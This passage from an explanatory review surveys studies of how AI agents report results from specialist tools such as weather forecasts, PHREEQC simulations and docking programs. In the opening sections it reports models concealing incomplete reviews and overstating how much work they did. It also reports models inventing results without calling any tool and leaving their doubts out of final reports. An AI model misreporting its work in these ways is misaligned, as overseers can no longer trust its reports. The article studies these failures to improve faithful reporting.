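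Runs whose reports overstated how much had been reviewed missed 58.2% of the hidden defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that read every file. Runs whose reports disclosed an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that something might be missing.

Dividing the work among several agents did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models more often read every file. But each model still hid the gap in 83–100% of the reviews it left incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in its documentation, which says that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

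One possible cause is training that rewards answers for looking successful. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and then trained models by rewarding them for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The review tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates don't apply to every review.

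Sometimes a language model writes a report with no system output to base it on. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called no tools but still reported stocks of bottled water and 450 emergency medical kits, and gave a submission number that did not exist.

### When the value is plausible but wrong

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared both kinds of failure in the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in which one tool call went wrong. Some calls returned an error message. Others returned a believable but false result, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list with one item missing.

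The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a false value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Versions with extended reasoning noticed fewer failures than the standard versions. Kraishan also told two of the models to check every result, but they detected false values at about the same rate (59.6% compared with 60.6%).

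The false values had little effect on whether the models completed their tasks. Kraishan explains that when a model only reads a value, an error in that value changes the model's report but not its actions. A test that measures only task outcomes can therefore miss the errors that reach the overseer.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often 14 models pass on false tool outputs. They use two rates:

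- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the model repeats false content that a tool returned to it.
- The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

If a model receives 100 false values and repeats 40, its adoption rate is 40%. If it could have answered 50 of the questions alone and repeated the false value for 15 of those, its override rate is 30%.

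| Tool | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | a plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent, a second language model that summarises documents | one false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | a number changed by up to a factor of two, with its sign reversed in half the cases | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code executor is the closest to a specialist system, because it calculates a number and returns it without an argument that the model could assess. But the tasks were arithmetic, and the models solved 85.3% of them without the tool. They cannot work out tomorrow's gusts or the shape of a protein in the same way, so they would have less reason to doubt a false value. In the search tests, adoption was indeed higher for facts that change quickly, which the models were less likely to know.

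In the code tests, the rate at which models adopted false values ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models often noticed the error when the sign was reversed. When the sign was right, they repeated about half of the false values even for problems they could solve alone.

### Doubts that never reach the reader

When the models repeated false content from search or code, they warned the user in only 4.2% of answers. Excluding Muse, which warned users far more often than the others, the figure was 1.5%.

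Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of the code runs in which they went on to give the false value. In most of these runs, the reasoning also contained the correct number. The reports left out the doubt that the overseer needed to see. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4–14% of code runs, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning.

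A false finding from a specialist tool can lead a language model to abandon a correct answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a small study, tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After each model answered, an image-analysis tool gave it a false finding. The models abandoned between 7.7% (Claude Opus 5) and 83.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their correct answers. When the same finding came as a radiologist's remark, they abandoned between 76.9% and 88.9%.

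The explanations for the new answers almost never mentioned the conflict, and most cited the image as evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first said the diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After the false remark, it reported that the dome shape was lost and that the image agreed with the radiologist. A doctor who reads this will think two independent readings agree, when one was copied from the other. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 13 to 18 usable cases per model.

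*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate with another model that works with images. The model changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%) after a tool returned a false output.

### What prompts and labels can do

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. One told the model to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge, one to verify conflicting outputs with further tool calls, and one to disclose conflicts to the user.

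| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing had the largest effect on search, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct results. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, while verifying left it unchanged. With specialist systems, though, a useful check needs a second source, because re-running a deterministic simulator only repeats the wrong value.

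Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced the models' adoption of false content from 75.4% to 70.3%, while the label "High" left it at 74.9%. The models responded to the label, but still repeated most of the false content marked as unreliable. Additional training did not help much either. The best of the main methods reduced adoption by 4.7 percentage points in one model, with slightly lower accuracy on correct results.

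These effects are small compared with the drop from 14.10% to 0.87% that the status line produced. This is probably because a model can recognise a missing value by reading the output, but a believable false value looks just like a correct one, so recognising it takes outside knowledge or other evidence.

### Should the reporting model correct the specialist?

A language model that simply passes on a specialist system's output repeats every mistake in it. Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested this in *When the Tool Decides* with a graph neural network, a system that learns from connected data. The network sorted research papers into 40 subjects based on their content and the citations between them. A Qwen2.5 language model could consult the network before giving its own answer.

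The language models repeated the network's label in 97.6–99.2% of cases. But the network was right for only 30% of papers whose citation links were mostly to papers on other subjects, and 71% of those linked mostly to papers on their own subject, so the models' answers were often wrong. The network also offered an anomaly score intended to flag likely errors. In 83% of cases, the models made a single call for the label and never requested the score, so their answers left it out. These were small models, and their instructions encouraged them to use the network.

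Greater independence from the specialist system does not necessarily make a language model's report more accurate. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven recent models sensor data from a simulated chemical plant and asked them to identify the fault, if there was one. The models were right in 64.7% of cases on their own and in 77.4% when they were also given a specialist system's diagnosis. The specialist system alone was right in 83.3%, so an overseer would on average have done better to read its diagnosis directly.

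Most of the loss came from correct diagnoses that the models rejected. In 295 cases the specialist system was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In another 99 cases the specialist system was wrong and the model's first answer was right, but its final answer was wrong in 15 of them.

Telling the models to weigh both sources reduced the number of correct answers they gave up from 15 to 6, but raised the number of corrections they missed from 140 to 161. When Kim also reminded them of their first answer, they never gave up a correct one, but they missed 215 of the 295 corrections. Neither instruction improved accuracy.

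The models also differed widely in how readily they changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted its own wrong answer, but kept only 25.0% of its correct answers when the specialist system was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all its correct answers and accepted none of the corrections. An overseer who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell whether it came from a model that tends to defer to the specialist system or one that keeps its own answer.

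At least one of the two original diagnoses was right in 92.8% of cases. If a report gave both, the overseer would still have to choose between them, but would have information that a single merged answer omits.

### What the report should say in each case

Suppose the harbour forecast gives a peak gust of 9.5 km/h and a storm surge of 0.8 m, and the reporting model detects a possible misplaced decimal point. If it writes 9.5 km/h without comment, the report is faithful to the forecast, but the harbour may stay open in a storm. Changing the figure to 95 km/h may make the report accurate, but the harbour master does not learn that the forecasting system has a fault that could affect its other figures.

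Silent correction can also introduce errors. A model that changes 9.5 to 95 because 95 seems more likely may also change a surprising value that is right. GPT-4o mini did this when it presented one to five years of work experience as a weakness. Readers of the finished report cannot tell which corrections are right.

The report should therefore always give the recorded value, and state any doubt separately with a reason. For the harbour, that could look like this:

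| What the record contains | What the report should say |
|---|---|
| An error status | "The forecast failed because of a timeout. There is no gust figure." |
| A success status and an empty gust field | "The forecast finished but returned no gust figure." |
| A gust of 9.5 km/h and a surge of 0.8 m | "The forecast gives a peak gust of 9.5 km/h. This does not fit the surge of 0.8 m and may be a decimal error. Please check it before deciding." |
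| A wrong but believable gust of 85 km/h | "The forecast gives a peak gust of 85 km/h", with any uncertainty in the record |

In the second case, "No strong gusts are expected" would be a serious error, because it presents missing data as good news. In the last case, the reporting model cannot detect that the value is wrong. The words "The forecast gives" at least keep the statement true and show the harbour master where the number came from. Catching the error requires another source, such as a second forecast or a wind gauge. The specialist system's own confidence score may not help, since systems such as AlphaFold can give wrong predictions high confidence scores.

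Ordinary software could copy the status and the value from the record, so that the language model writes only the explanation and any doubts. This would prevent the model from changing the value, but not from raising unnecessary doubts. If models question good values as often as they did in Kraishan's trials, about one case in four, harbour masters may soon stop reading the warnings. If a warning gives a specific reason, such as the mismatch between gust and surge, they can quickly judge whether it deserves attention.

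## How does a correct result get lost on its way into the report?

The failures described so far began with a missing or wrong value. A report can also be wrong when the specialist system returns the right value, because the reporting model either never reads that value or bases its answer on another file.

Long outputs make this more likely. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and every token costs money, so the software around the model usually shortens long outputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits the output of external tools to 25,000 tokens by default. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later use only 27% of the tokens that their tools return. But it is hard to predict which ones they will need.

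Some software cuts long outputs before the model reads them. The system in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) passes on any output up to a set length in full. From a longer output, the model receives only the beginning and the end, with a notice between them that gives the full size and the location of a file with the complete text. The code editor Cursor writes long outputs to a file instead of truncating them, because truncation "can lead to data loss", as Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery*. The agent reads the end of the file first, then more if it needs to.

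### What truncation removes

Structured data usually lists its fields in a fixed order, so cutting it off at a fixed length always removes the same fields from the end. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measures this in an agent that reads records of Linux system activity to find the cause of a fault.

The software kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. This shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results over 720 runs, although even the longest input filled less than 6% of the context window. When a result was shortened, one list still reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a second list in 4.7%. The agent solved 40–55 of 60 cases when the evidence was in the first list and 0–24 when it was in the second.

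This match does not prove that the cut caused the errors. When Sehgal and colleagues added the cut to a repaired version of the software, the agent still found the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. But it typically needed 68 tool calls with the cut and 53 without it. The culprit was the busiest process on the computer, so it also appeared at the top of other tables.

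In data from a real deployment, the culprit did not stand out in this way, and the cut removed all 128 records in the list that contained it. The agent found the culprit in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it. These runs are too few to settle the question, but the results fit the researchers' conclusion that a cut causes errors mainly when the agent has no other way to find the answer. If a harbour forecast lists its gust probabilities last, the same kind of cut could remove them every time.

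Agents rarely ask for the rest of a long result. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no request for a second part in the logs of one product that connects coding agents to other services. When they placed the needed item at the top of the first part more often, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, so what mattered was whether the first part included the item at all.

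When output is cut, a notice that explains how to recover the missing text can help. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* (2026) examined, agents followed a cut with a narrower query in 76.9% of cases with such a notice. They did so in 44.0% of cases when the notice only marked the cut, though there were only 50 of these.

Some information disappears even earlier, between a database and the agent's software. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biological resources and confirmed 91 failures, 77 of them in the interfaces that connect the resources to the agent. One interface returned at most 1,000 search results from a database with more than 61,000 entries. Another retrieved microbial genomes but dropped the completeness and contamination scores that biologists need to judge a genome's quality.

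The agent usually reported visible errors such as refused access, but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete. Singh and colleagues searched for such weaknesses, so their count does not show how common these weaknesses are in ordinary use.

### One result in two files

A correct result can also get lost when the software cuts nothing. Zhang and colleagues showed this with PHREEQC, which researchers and consultants use to study problems such as groundwater pollution and mineral deposits in geothermal wells.

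In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), agents had to answer 200 multiple-choice questions by setting up a simulation, running it and choosing the result from four options. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse when they received a table of contents instead of the simulator's output. The suggested explanation was that these models could not navigate the output reliably.

For the new study, Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 200 questions and kept the 158 in which the correct option, and no other, exactly matched the simulator's value. The wrong numeric options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent cannot find the answer by estimating. The researchers then varied how the agent received the printout, PHREEQC's standard output file.

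| Delivery | What the agent received after a simulation |
|---|---|
| Inline | The printout, without its middle if it exceeded 100,000 characters |
| Contents list | The printout's section names and starting lines, so that the agent could read the parts it wanted |
| Search | No text from the printout, but a tool for searching it |
| Hybrid | The printout if it fit within 100,000 characters, otherwise the contents list |
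| Contents list with file instruction | The contents list and an instruction to answer from the printout |
| Contents list with rounding instruction | The contents list and an instruction to round correctly |

GPT-5.1's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with the contents list than with the inline printout, and GPT-5.2's was 7.9 points lower. Only GPT-5.1's drop was statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Search lowered both models' accuracy by similar amounts. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than one point with the contents list.

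One question shows what went wrong. It asks for the pH after a small amount of sulphuric acid enters pure water, and the options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly. It also asked PHREEQC to write the pH to a second file, which an agent can do for any quantity it chooses. The same result therefore appeared twice:

- in the printout: 2.751
- in the agent's own file: 2.75065

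GPT-5.1 answered 2.751 when it received the printout inline. When it received the contents list instead, it opened only its own file and dropped the last two digits of 2.75065, answering 2.750 rather than the correctly rounded 2.751.

Zhang and colleagues call it evidence substitution when the agent leaves the tool's standard output unopened and answers from an output it defined itself. With the contents list, GPT-5.4 skipped the printout in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%. The earlier explanation therefore does not cover the main problem, which is that the GPT models often did not try to navigate the printout at all. GPT-5.4 also skipped the printout for 97 of 145 questions when it had to give a number without answer options, so the options did not cause this behaviour.

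### Locating the loss by re-running

A wrong answer alone does not show which step failed. Because PHREEQC is deterministic, the researchers could rebuild every input file from the agents' logs and rerun all 11,007 simulator calls. For each run with a numeric question, a program then checked the three stages from the first section: whether the agent had computed the correct value (*p*), seen it (*s*) and used it as the answer (*c*).

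The first stage that fails is where the agent lost the answer. Identifying that stage doesn't require a human or language model to judge the agent's reasoning. In the pH example, the agent computed and saw the value but did not use it. The value counts as seen because 2.75065 rounds to it.

The re-runs were reliable. Of 5,009 printouts that the researchers compared with the originals, 4,971 were identical and the other 38 differed only in line order. The search for values is less certain, because a matching number may describe a different quantity. When the researchers read 58 numeric runs themselves, they agreed with the program on 52.

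The results show where the GPT models lost correct answers. Each rate covers only the runs that passed the stage before.

| Model and delivery | Computed (*p*) | Seen (*s*) | Used (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, contents list | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2, inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, contents list | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4, inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
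| GPT-5.4, contents list | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

For GPT-5.2, multiplying the three rates gives about 60% inline and 47% with the contents list, before adding lucky answers (*u* in the formula). The model computed the correct value nearly equally often in both conditions, so most of the drop came in later stages, especially the last.

GPT-5.4 had similar losses in the last two stages, but it also computed the correct value more often with the contents list. The two effects partly cancelled out, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the evidence substitution.

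In these comparisons, each agent set up its own simulations, which could differ between conditions. The researchers therefore took 131 of GPT-5.2's inline runs and stopped each one at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run from that point, once with the printout and once with the contents list, without letting the agent run new simulations. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the printout and 61.8% with the contents list.

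This loss of 9.4 points (95% interval: 4.6 to 14.5) must come from the delivery, because the simulation was the same. The loss was about as large for printouts short enough to fit inline, so output length does not explain it.

### Why naming the file worked

The pH example looks like a rounding mistake, so one possible fix is to tell the agent to round correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared this fix with an instruction to treat the printout as the authoritative source and not to answer from the agent's own files.

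| Model | Added instruction | Skipped the printout | Used the value after seeing it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Round correctly | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Answer from the printout | 0.0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Round correctly | 45.9% | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Answer from the printout | 1.6% | 99.2% | 61.7% |

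With the rounding instruction, the agents kept reading their own files. When a value rounded to the correct option but truncated to a wrong one, they still chose the wrong one in 31 of 44 cases. They seem to have matched digits instead of calculating. Across the experiments, the GPT models chose the truncated option in 72% of such cases when it matched the first digits of the number, but in only 39% when the option and the number were in different notations.

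Naming the printout made rounding unnecessary, because the printout already gives each value with the same number of digits as the options. Naming it also prevented mistakes unrelated to rounding, in which the agent answered with a quantity from its own file that was not the one in the question. Even when the researchers counted all truncated answers as correct, GPT-5.1 did 8.5 points worse with the contents list than inline.

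The file instruction also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.1 remained about five points below its inline accuracy, but no longer because it failed to use values it had seen.

The hybrid delivery worked about as well, with GPT-5.2 answering 67.9% of questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answering 61.8%. Its advantage is that the developer does not need to know which file is authoritative. For outputs that fit, showing them in full seems the simplest remedy, especially since the contents list reduced the GPT models' input by only about 6–13%.

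The researchers tested only one wording of each instruction. They also ran the Claude models without extended thinking and the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort, so newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

### What carries over to other systems

A run can be repeated exactly only if the system is deterministic and the input was saved. A detector can process a stored image again, but a robot cannot repeat an encounter with a person in a corridor, and a live database may have changed since the query. The group's earlier paper reports that even among geochemistry programs, the leading commercial alternatives do not match PHREEQC's reproducibility.

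But only the first of the three checks needs a re-run, and a complete record, such as a log of the robot's position, can replace that re-run. The other two checks need the text that the reporting model received and the report it wrote. Ordinary logs are often inadequate because, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, they contain only what the tool delivered to the model, which may not be everything the tool produced. Developers should save both the full output and the delivered version, since the log alone can't show that a value was lost before logging.

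The accuracy figures apply less well to reports, because they come from multiple-choice answers. The test counts 2.750 as wrong, but a difference of 0.001 in pH would seldom affect a decision. A report that gave the pH as 2.75065 would be faithful. Truncation matters more near a limit. If a port closes when gusts reach 120 km/h, rounding a forecast of 119.96 to 120.0 would close it, but truncating the forecast to 119.9 would not.

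The test also required the agents to choose one of the options. An experienced PHREEQC user, who was allowed to decline, answered 60 of 75 questions correctly, got two wrong and declined 13. A reporting model could likewise say that it found no reliable value. The 9.4-point loss is therefore not an estimate of how often written reports would mislead their readers.

In another respect, the test may understate the problem, because questions that each ask for a single result cannot show what a longer report would leave out. An agent's file contains only the quantities it requested. If the agent requests the average gust but not the probability of stronger gusts, a report based on that file could match it and still be incomplete.

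## Does the uncertainty in forecasts and protein predictions reach the reader?

A PHREEQC run returns one pH value, so a report can get the number wrong but has no range of outcomes to leave out. Ensemble weather forecasts and AlphaFold also indicate how far off their predictions may be, the forecasts through differences between runs and AlphaFold through confidence scores. A report can easily omit this information, because the text reads more smoothly without it and what remains still matches the output.

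### What a single figure leaves out

Suppose a town has a flood wall 5 m high. A river forecast with ten runs gives these peak levels on two different days:

| Day | Peak level in each run, in metres | Average | Runs above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 5.6, 5.9 | 3.7 | 2 of 10 |
| Thursday | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.6, 3.7, 3.7, 3.8, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0 | 3.7 | 0 of 10 |

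On both days, a faithful report could read, "The forecast gives an average peak of 3.7 m, which is 1.3 m below the top of the wall." On Monday, that sentence leaves out the two runs in which the river floods the town.

Adding the standard deviation, a common measure of how far values lie from their average, would not be enough. Monday's is about 1 m, and "3.7 m, give or take 1 m" suggests levels between 2.7 m and 4.7 m, all below the top of the wall. The danger comes from the few extreme runs, so the report has to mention them separately.

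The town can put up temporary barriers for €20,000, and a flood would cost it €1 million. On average, the barriers are worth the money if the chance of a flood exceeds 2% (€20,000 divided by €1 million). Monday's 20% is ten times that threshold, but the report omits the probability, which the town needs to make the decision.

A town downstream with a 5.7 m wall would need a different figure, because only one run exceeds that level. If the software around the language model has the wall's height, it can count the runs that exceed that height and put the count in the report. The model then doesn't have to judge whether the tail is worth mentioning.

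Leaving out the probability also makes the forecast harder to check afterwards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single-figure forecast is only a summary of a predicted distribution. A good distribution is calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and sharp, meaning that it is as narrow as calibration allows.

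The Brier score tests a probability forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true risk is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 0% scores 0.20. Forecasters therefore score better when they state the risk, but a forecast of "3.7 m" contains no probability to score. The survey by Xu and colleagues excludes papers that use language models only to write reports, as well as commentary that nobody can score.

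### Turning a probability into a word

A report may mention a risk without giving a number. "Flooding is possible" could describe a 2% or a 60% chance, so the writer and the reader may have different figures in mind.

Some organisations define such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "unlikely" for one of at most 33%. By this definition, "Flooding is unlikely" would correctly describe Monday's forecast. But an official who reads it may well leave the barriers in storage, even though the risk is ten times the level at which using them is worth the cost. "Flooding is unlikely (2 of 10 runs)" is barely longer and lets the official apply the town's own threshold.

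A town could also check whether the language model's words are calibrated by collecting every report that described a flood as "unlikely" and counting how many floods followed. But a model that picks words because they sound natural might use "unlikely" for a 5% chance in one report and a 40% chance in the next, and the count would then show only an average of the two.

### A high score for weather texts

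Forecasters at the 122 offices of the US National Weather Service write Area Forecast Discussions, which explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write these discussions from the output of WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model. They collected 7,732 discussions that forecasters at 13 offices wrote between January and April 2026, and paired them with WeatherNext 2 data. They kept two offices, in Boston and in Morristown, Tennessee, out of the training and tested the model on those offices' 1,033 cases.

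During training, the model wrote four versions of each text, and software rewarded the better ones. A version earned points for a temperature close to the forecast, for the right wind direction and pressure pattern, and for the headings and vocabulary that forecasters use. The "before" scores below come from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the forecasters' texts. That fine-tuning had made no measurable difference.

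| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Grounding | the text with the forecast data | 0.881 | 0.940 |
| Style-Align | use of 11 technical terms with a forecaster's text | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Met-Align | two- and three-digit numbers with a forecaster's text | 14.05% | 13.73% |

Input-Grounding is the measure closest to faithfulness. It is the average of three checks:

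- Temperature: full marks if any number in the text is within 3°F of the forecast temperature, and half marks if one is within 10°F.
- Wind: whether the correct direction appears.
- Pressure: whether the text identifies the pressure pattern, for example by mentioning "high pressure" when the forecast is above 1,020 hPa.

Suppose the forecast is 41°F with a northwest wind and a pressure of 1,024 hPa. The text "High pressure brings temperatures near 70°F and northwest winds of 40 mph" would score a perfect 1.0, even though its temperature is wrong by 29 degrees. The definition accepts any number in the text that is within three of the forecast temperature, so the wind speed of 40 counts as a match for 41.

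The increase from 0.881 to 0.940 amounts to passing one more check in about every sixth text. It is hard to tell which check improved, because the temperature reward was already at its maximum at the first training step and the combined reward for wind, pressure and the warmth of the air mass stayed near 0.8 throughout.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have learned to mention many temperatures so that at least one would be close enough. They consider this unlikely because Input-Grounding remained high at the two unseen offices. But Input-Grounding has the same weakness as the reward, so mentioning many temperatures would raise it too.

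The forecast data also include the ensemble spread, but no measure or reward uses it. A model that never mentioned uncertainty could still get full marks in all 1,033 cases. A fourth check could compare the spread with the range given in the text.

Input-Grounding also does not penalise statements that have no basis in the data. In a printed example for Louisville, Kentucky, the model received forecast values for one place and time, but it described a dry weather boundary across the area and in its reasoning mentioned an approaching low over the Ozarks, hundreds of kilometres away. A forecaster had described the same boundary in the original discussion. Louisville was not one of the two test offices, so the model may have memorised that discussion during training.

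The clearest improvement after training was that the texts used far more of the forecasters' vocabulary, but the share of matching numbers stayed at about 14%. Singh and colleagues attribute this low share mainly to the data, because forecasters write about several days and the model received only one six-hour forecast. Still, texts that sound more professional without containing more of the right numbers could give readers unjustified confidence.

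No forecaster judged the texts. The researchers envisage meteorologists eventually editing drafts by such models instead of writing their own. An editor who saw only the draft could not tell that the ensemble runs had disagreed.

### When the expert's text is the standard

A second way to test a weather report is to compare it with an expert's. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models that write and run Python code to analyse weather data. The models could also call a forecasting model, a climate simulator and a database of past averages. The benchmark's 2,230 questions range from simple look-ups to full reports.

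The best system, based on GPT-5.2, named the right place in 90.4% of location questions. Its written reports scored only 0.27 out of 1, though this was the highest score of any system tested. It scored 0.43 on forecasts for the continental United States, but every model failed completely at three-month global outlooks.

To calculate the score, a language model splits both texts into separate claims and decides whether the other text supports, contradicts or does not address each one. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expert's text supports, leaving out those it does not address. Recall is the share of the expert's claims that the model's report supports. The final score combines the two:

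score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A low score can come mainly from omissions. Suppose a report makes ten claims, and the expert's text supports four, contradicts one and does not address five. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.8. If the expert made 20 claims and the report supports four of them, its recall is 0.2. The score is then 0.32, although the report contradicts the expert only once. (The actual calculation uses the judge's probabilities instead of whole claims.)

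This test covers much more of a report's content than AFDBench's three checks, but it does not measure faithfulness. The expert may have used information the model never received, so a report that matches its data perfectly could still score badly. The 0.27 and the 0.940 are therefore not comparable.

Reporting uncertainty, such as a 20% flood risk, raises the score only if the expert also reported it. Even then, leaving out the flood risk lowers the score about as much as leaving out a remark about cloud cover.

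### Invented confidence and lost peaks

Some systems have the opposite problem and state a confidence level that the record does not contain. *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-Meteorologist, in which several GPT-4o agents turn an hourly forecast into a report. One agent writes a summary, an explanation, any warnings and a "self-assessed confidence level".

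The forecast gives one value per hour for each quantity, with no ensemble. In the river example, this would be like receiving only the 3.7 m without knowing whether it came from Monday or Thursday. The agent also receives 20-year averages, which show whether the forecast is unusual for the season but not how certain it is. The researchers leave ensemble data and a quantitative evaluation to future work.

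*Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also handles longer forecasts. Software first combines the hourly values into six-hour and daily ones. For forecasts of five to ten days, the language model does not receive the hourly table. The six-hour records keep the highest and lowest temperatures, but for wind they list only the average speed and direction and, optionally, the maximum speed, leaving out the gusts in the hourly forecast.

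If the hourly wind speeds are 5, 5, 6, 25, 6 and 5 m/s, the six-hour average is 8.7 m/s. That is a fresh breeze, so the average hides the hour of storm-force wind before the language model writes anything. Averaging across an ensemble hides extreme runs in the same way.

The group tested the system on forecasts for four cities in October 2025 and published the reports with comments but no error rates. In the report on Da Nang, Vietnam, the model removed the forecast's uncertainty just by writing about the coming days in the past tense. It wrote "over 130 mm recorded" for 23 October. The amount matches the forecast, but a reader would take it for a measurement. The published prompt for AI-Meteorologist describes the task as summarising "past or present" data and not generating a forecast, which may explain the mistake if the newer version uses similar wording.

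Each report also has three to five keywords, which should make the text easier to check against the data. For Manila, the keywords included "warm_anomaly", although Sukhorukov and colleagues note that the highest temperatures may have been slightly below normal. For Chennai, they included both "strong_wind" and "stable_conditions". Since the same model writes the keywords and the summary, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

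### Caveats in the text, confidence in the label

Docking programs predict how a small molecule, such as a possible drug, fits into a protein. They return several candidate positions, called poses, each with a score. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) gave GPT-5 further measurements of each pose, such as how deeply the molecule is buried and whether atoms overlap. GPT-5 had to choose the best pose, explain its choice, list the uncertainties and state its confidence.

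The test covered ten pairs of proteins and molecules whose real arrangement, or pose, is known from experiments. GPT-5 chose the pose closest to the experimental one in five cases. The docking program's own score was also right in five, because the researchers had selected five of its successes and five of its failures. Random choice would have been right 7.7% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct |
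|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 2 |
| Medium-high | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |

If the labels were informative, "high" should have the best success rate, but it did worse than "medium". Khiari and colleagues stress that there is far too little data for a conclusion. "High" had two correct answers out of four, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 85%, and one more correct answer would have tied it with "medium".

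The individual reports are more informative than the totals. In one, GPT-5 chose with high confidence a pose for a molecule in the enzyme carbonic anhydrase 2. In the text, it noted that the strain energies, which measure how far the molecule is bent out of its preferred shape, were suspiciously high for all 20 poses. It also warned that water molecules and the positions of hydrogen atoms could affect the result.

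These were sensible caveats, and the researchers think the second may partly explain what went wrong. The chosen pose was 5.28 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from the experimental position, while the best available pose was 0.96 ångströms away. This was the largest gap in the test.

A chemist who reads only the label would not learn about these doubts. Even the text understated them as a chance that a more detailed calculation might "reshuffle close runners-up slightly", although the correct pose was not among GPT-5's top seven.

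The caveat about strain, even if it is accurate, also gives the reader little help in deciding which results to distrust. It appears in all four reports that the paper examines in detail, two of which give the right pose and two the wrong one. GPT-5 also attached the caveat to different confidence labels, "medium" in three of the reports and "high" in the fourth.

A reader also can't identify wrong choices by checking how well the explanation matches the measurements. GPT-5 stated how much weight it had given to each type of measurement, and the researchers compared the ranking of these weights with a ranking of how much the chosen pose stood out on each type. The median agreement was 0.80 for correct choices and 0.87 for wrong ones, where 1 means complete agreement. In the carbonic anhydrase case, the wrong pose had better measurements, with no overlapping atoms and 93.8% of its atoms buried,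 compared with 75.0% for the right pose. GPT-5 described these measurements correctly, which made its wrong choice convincing.

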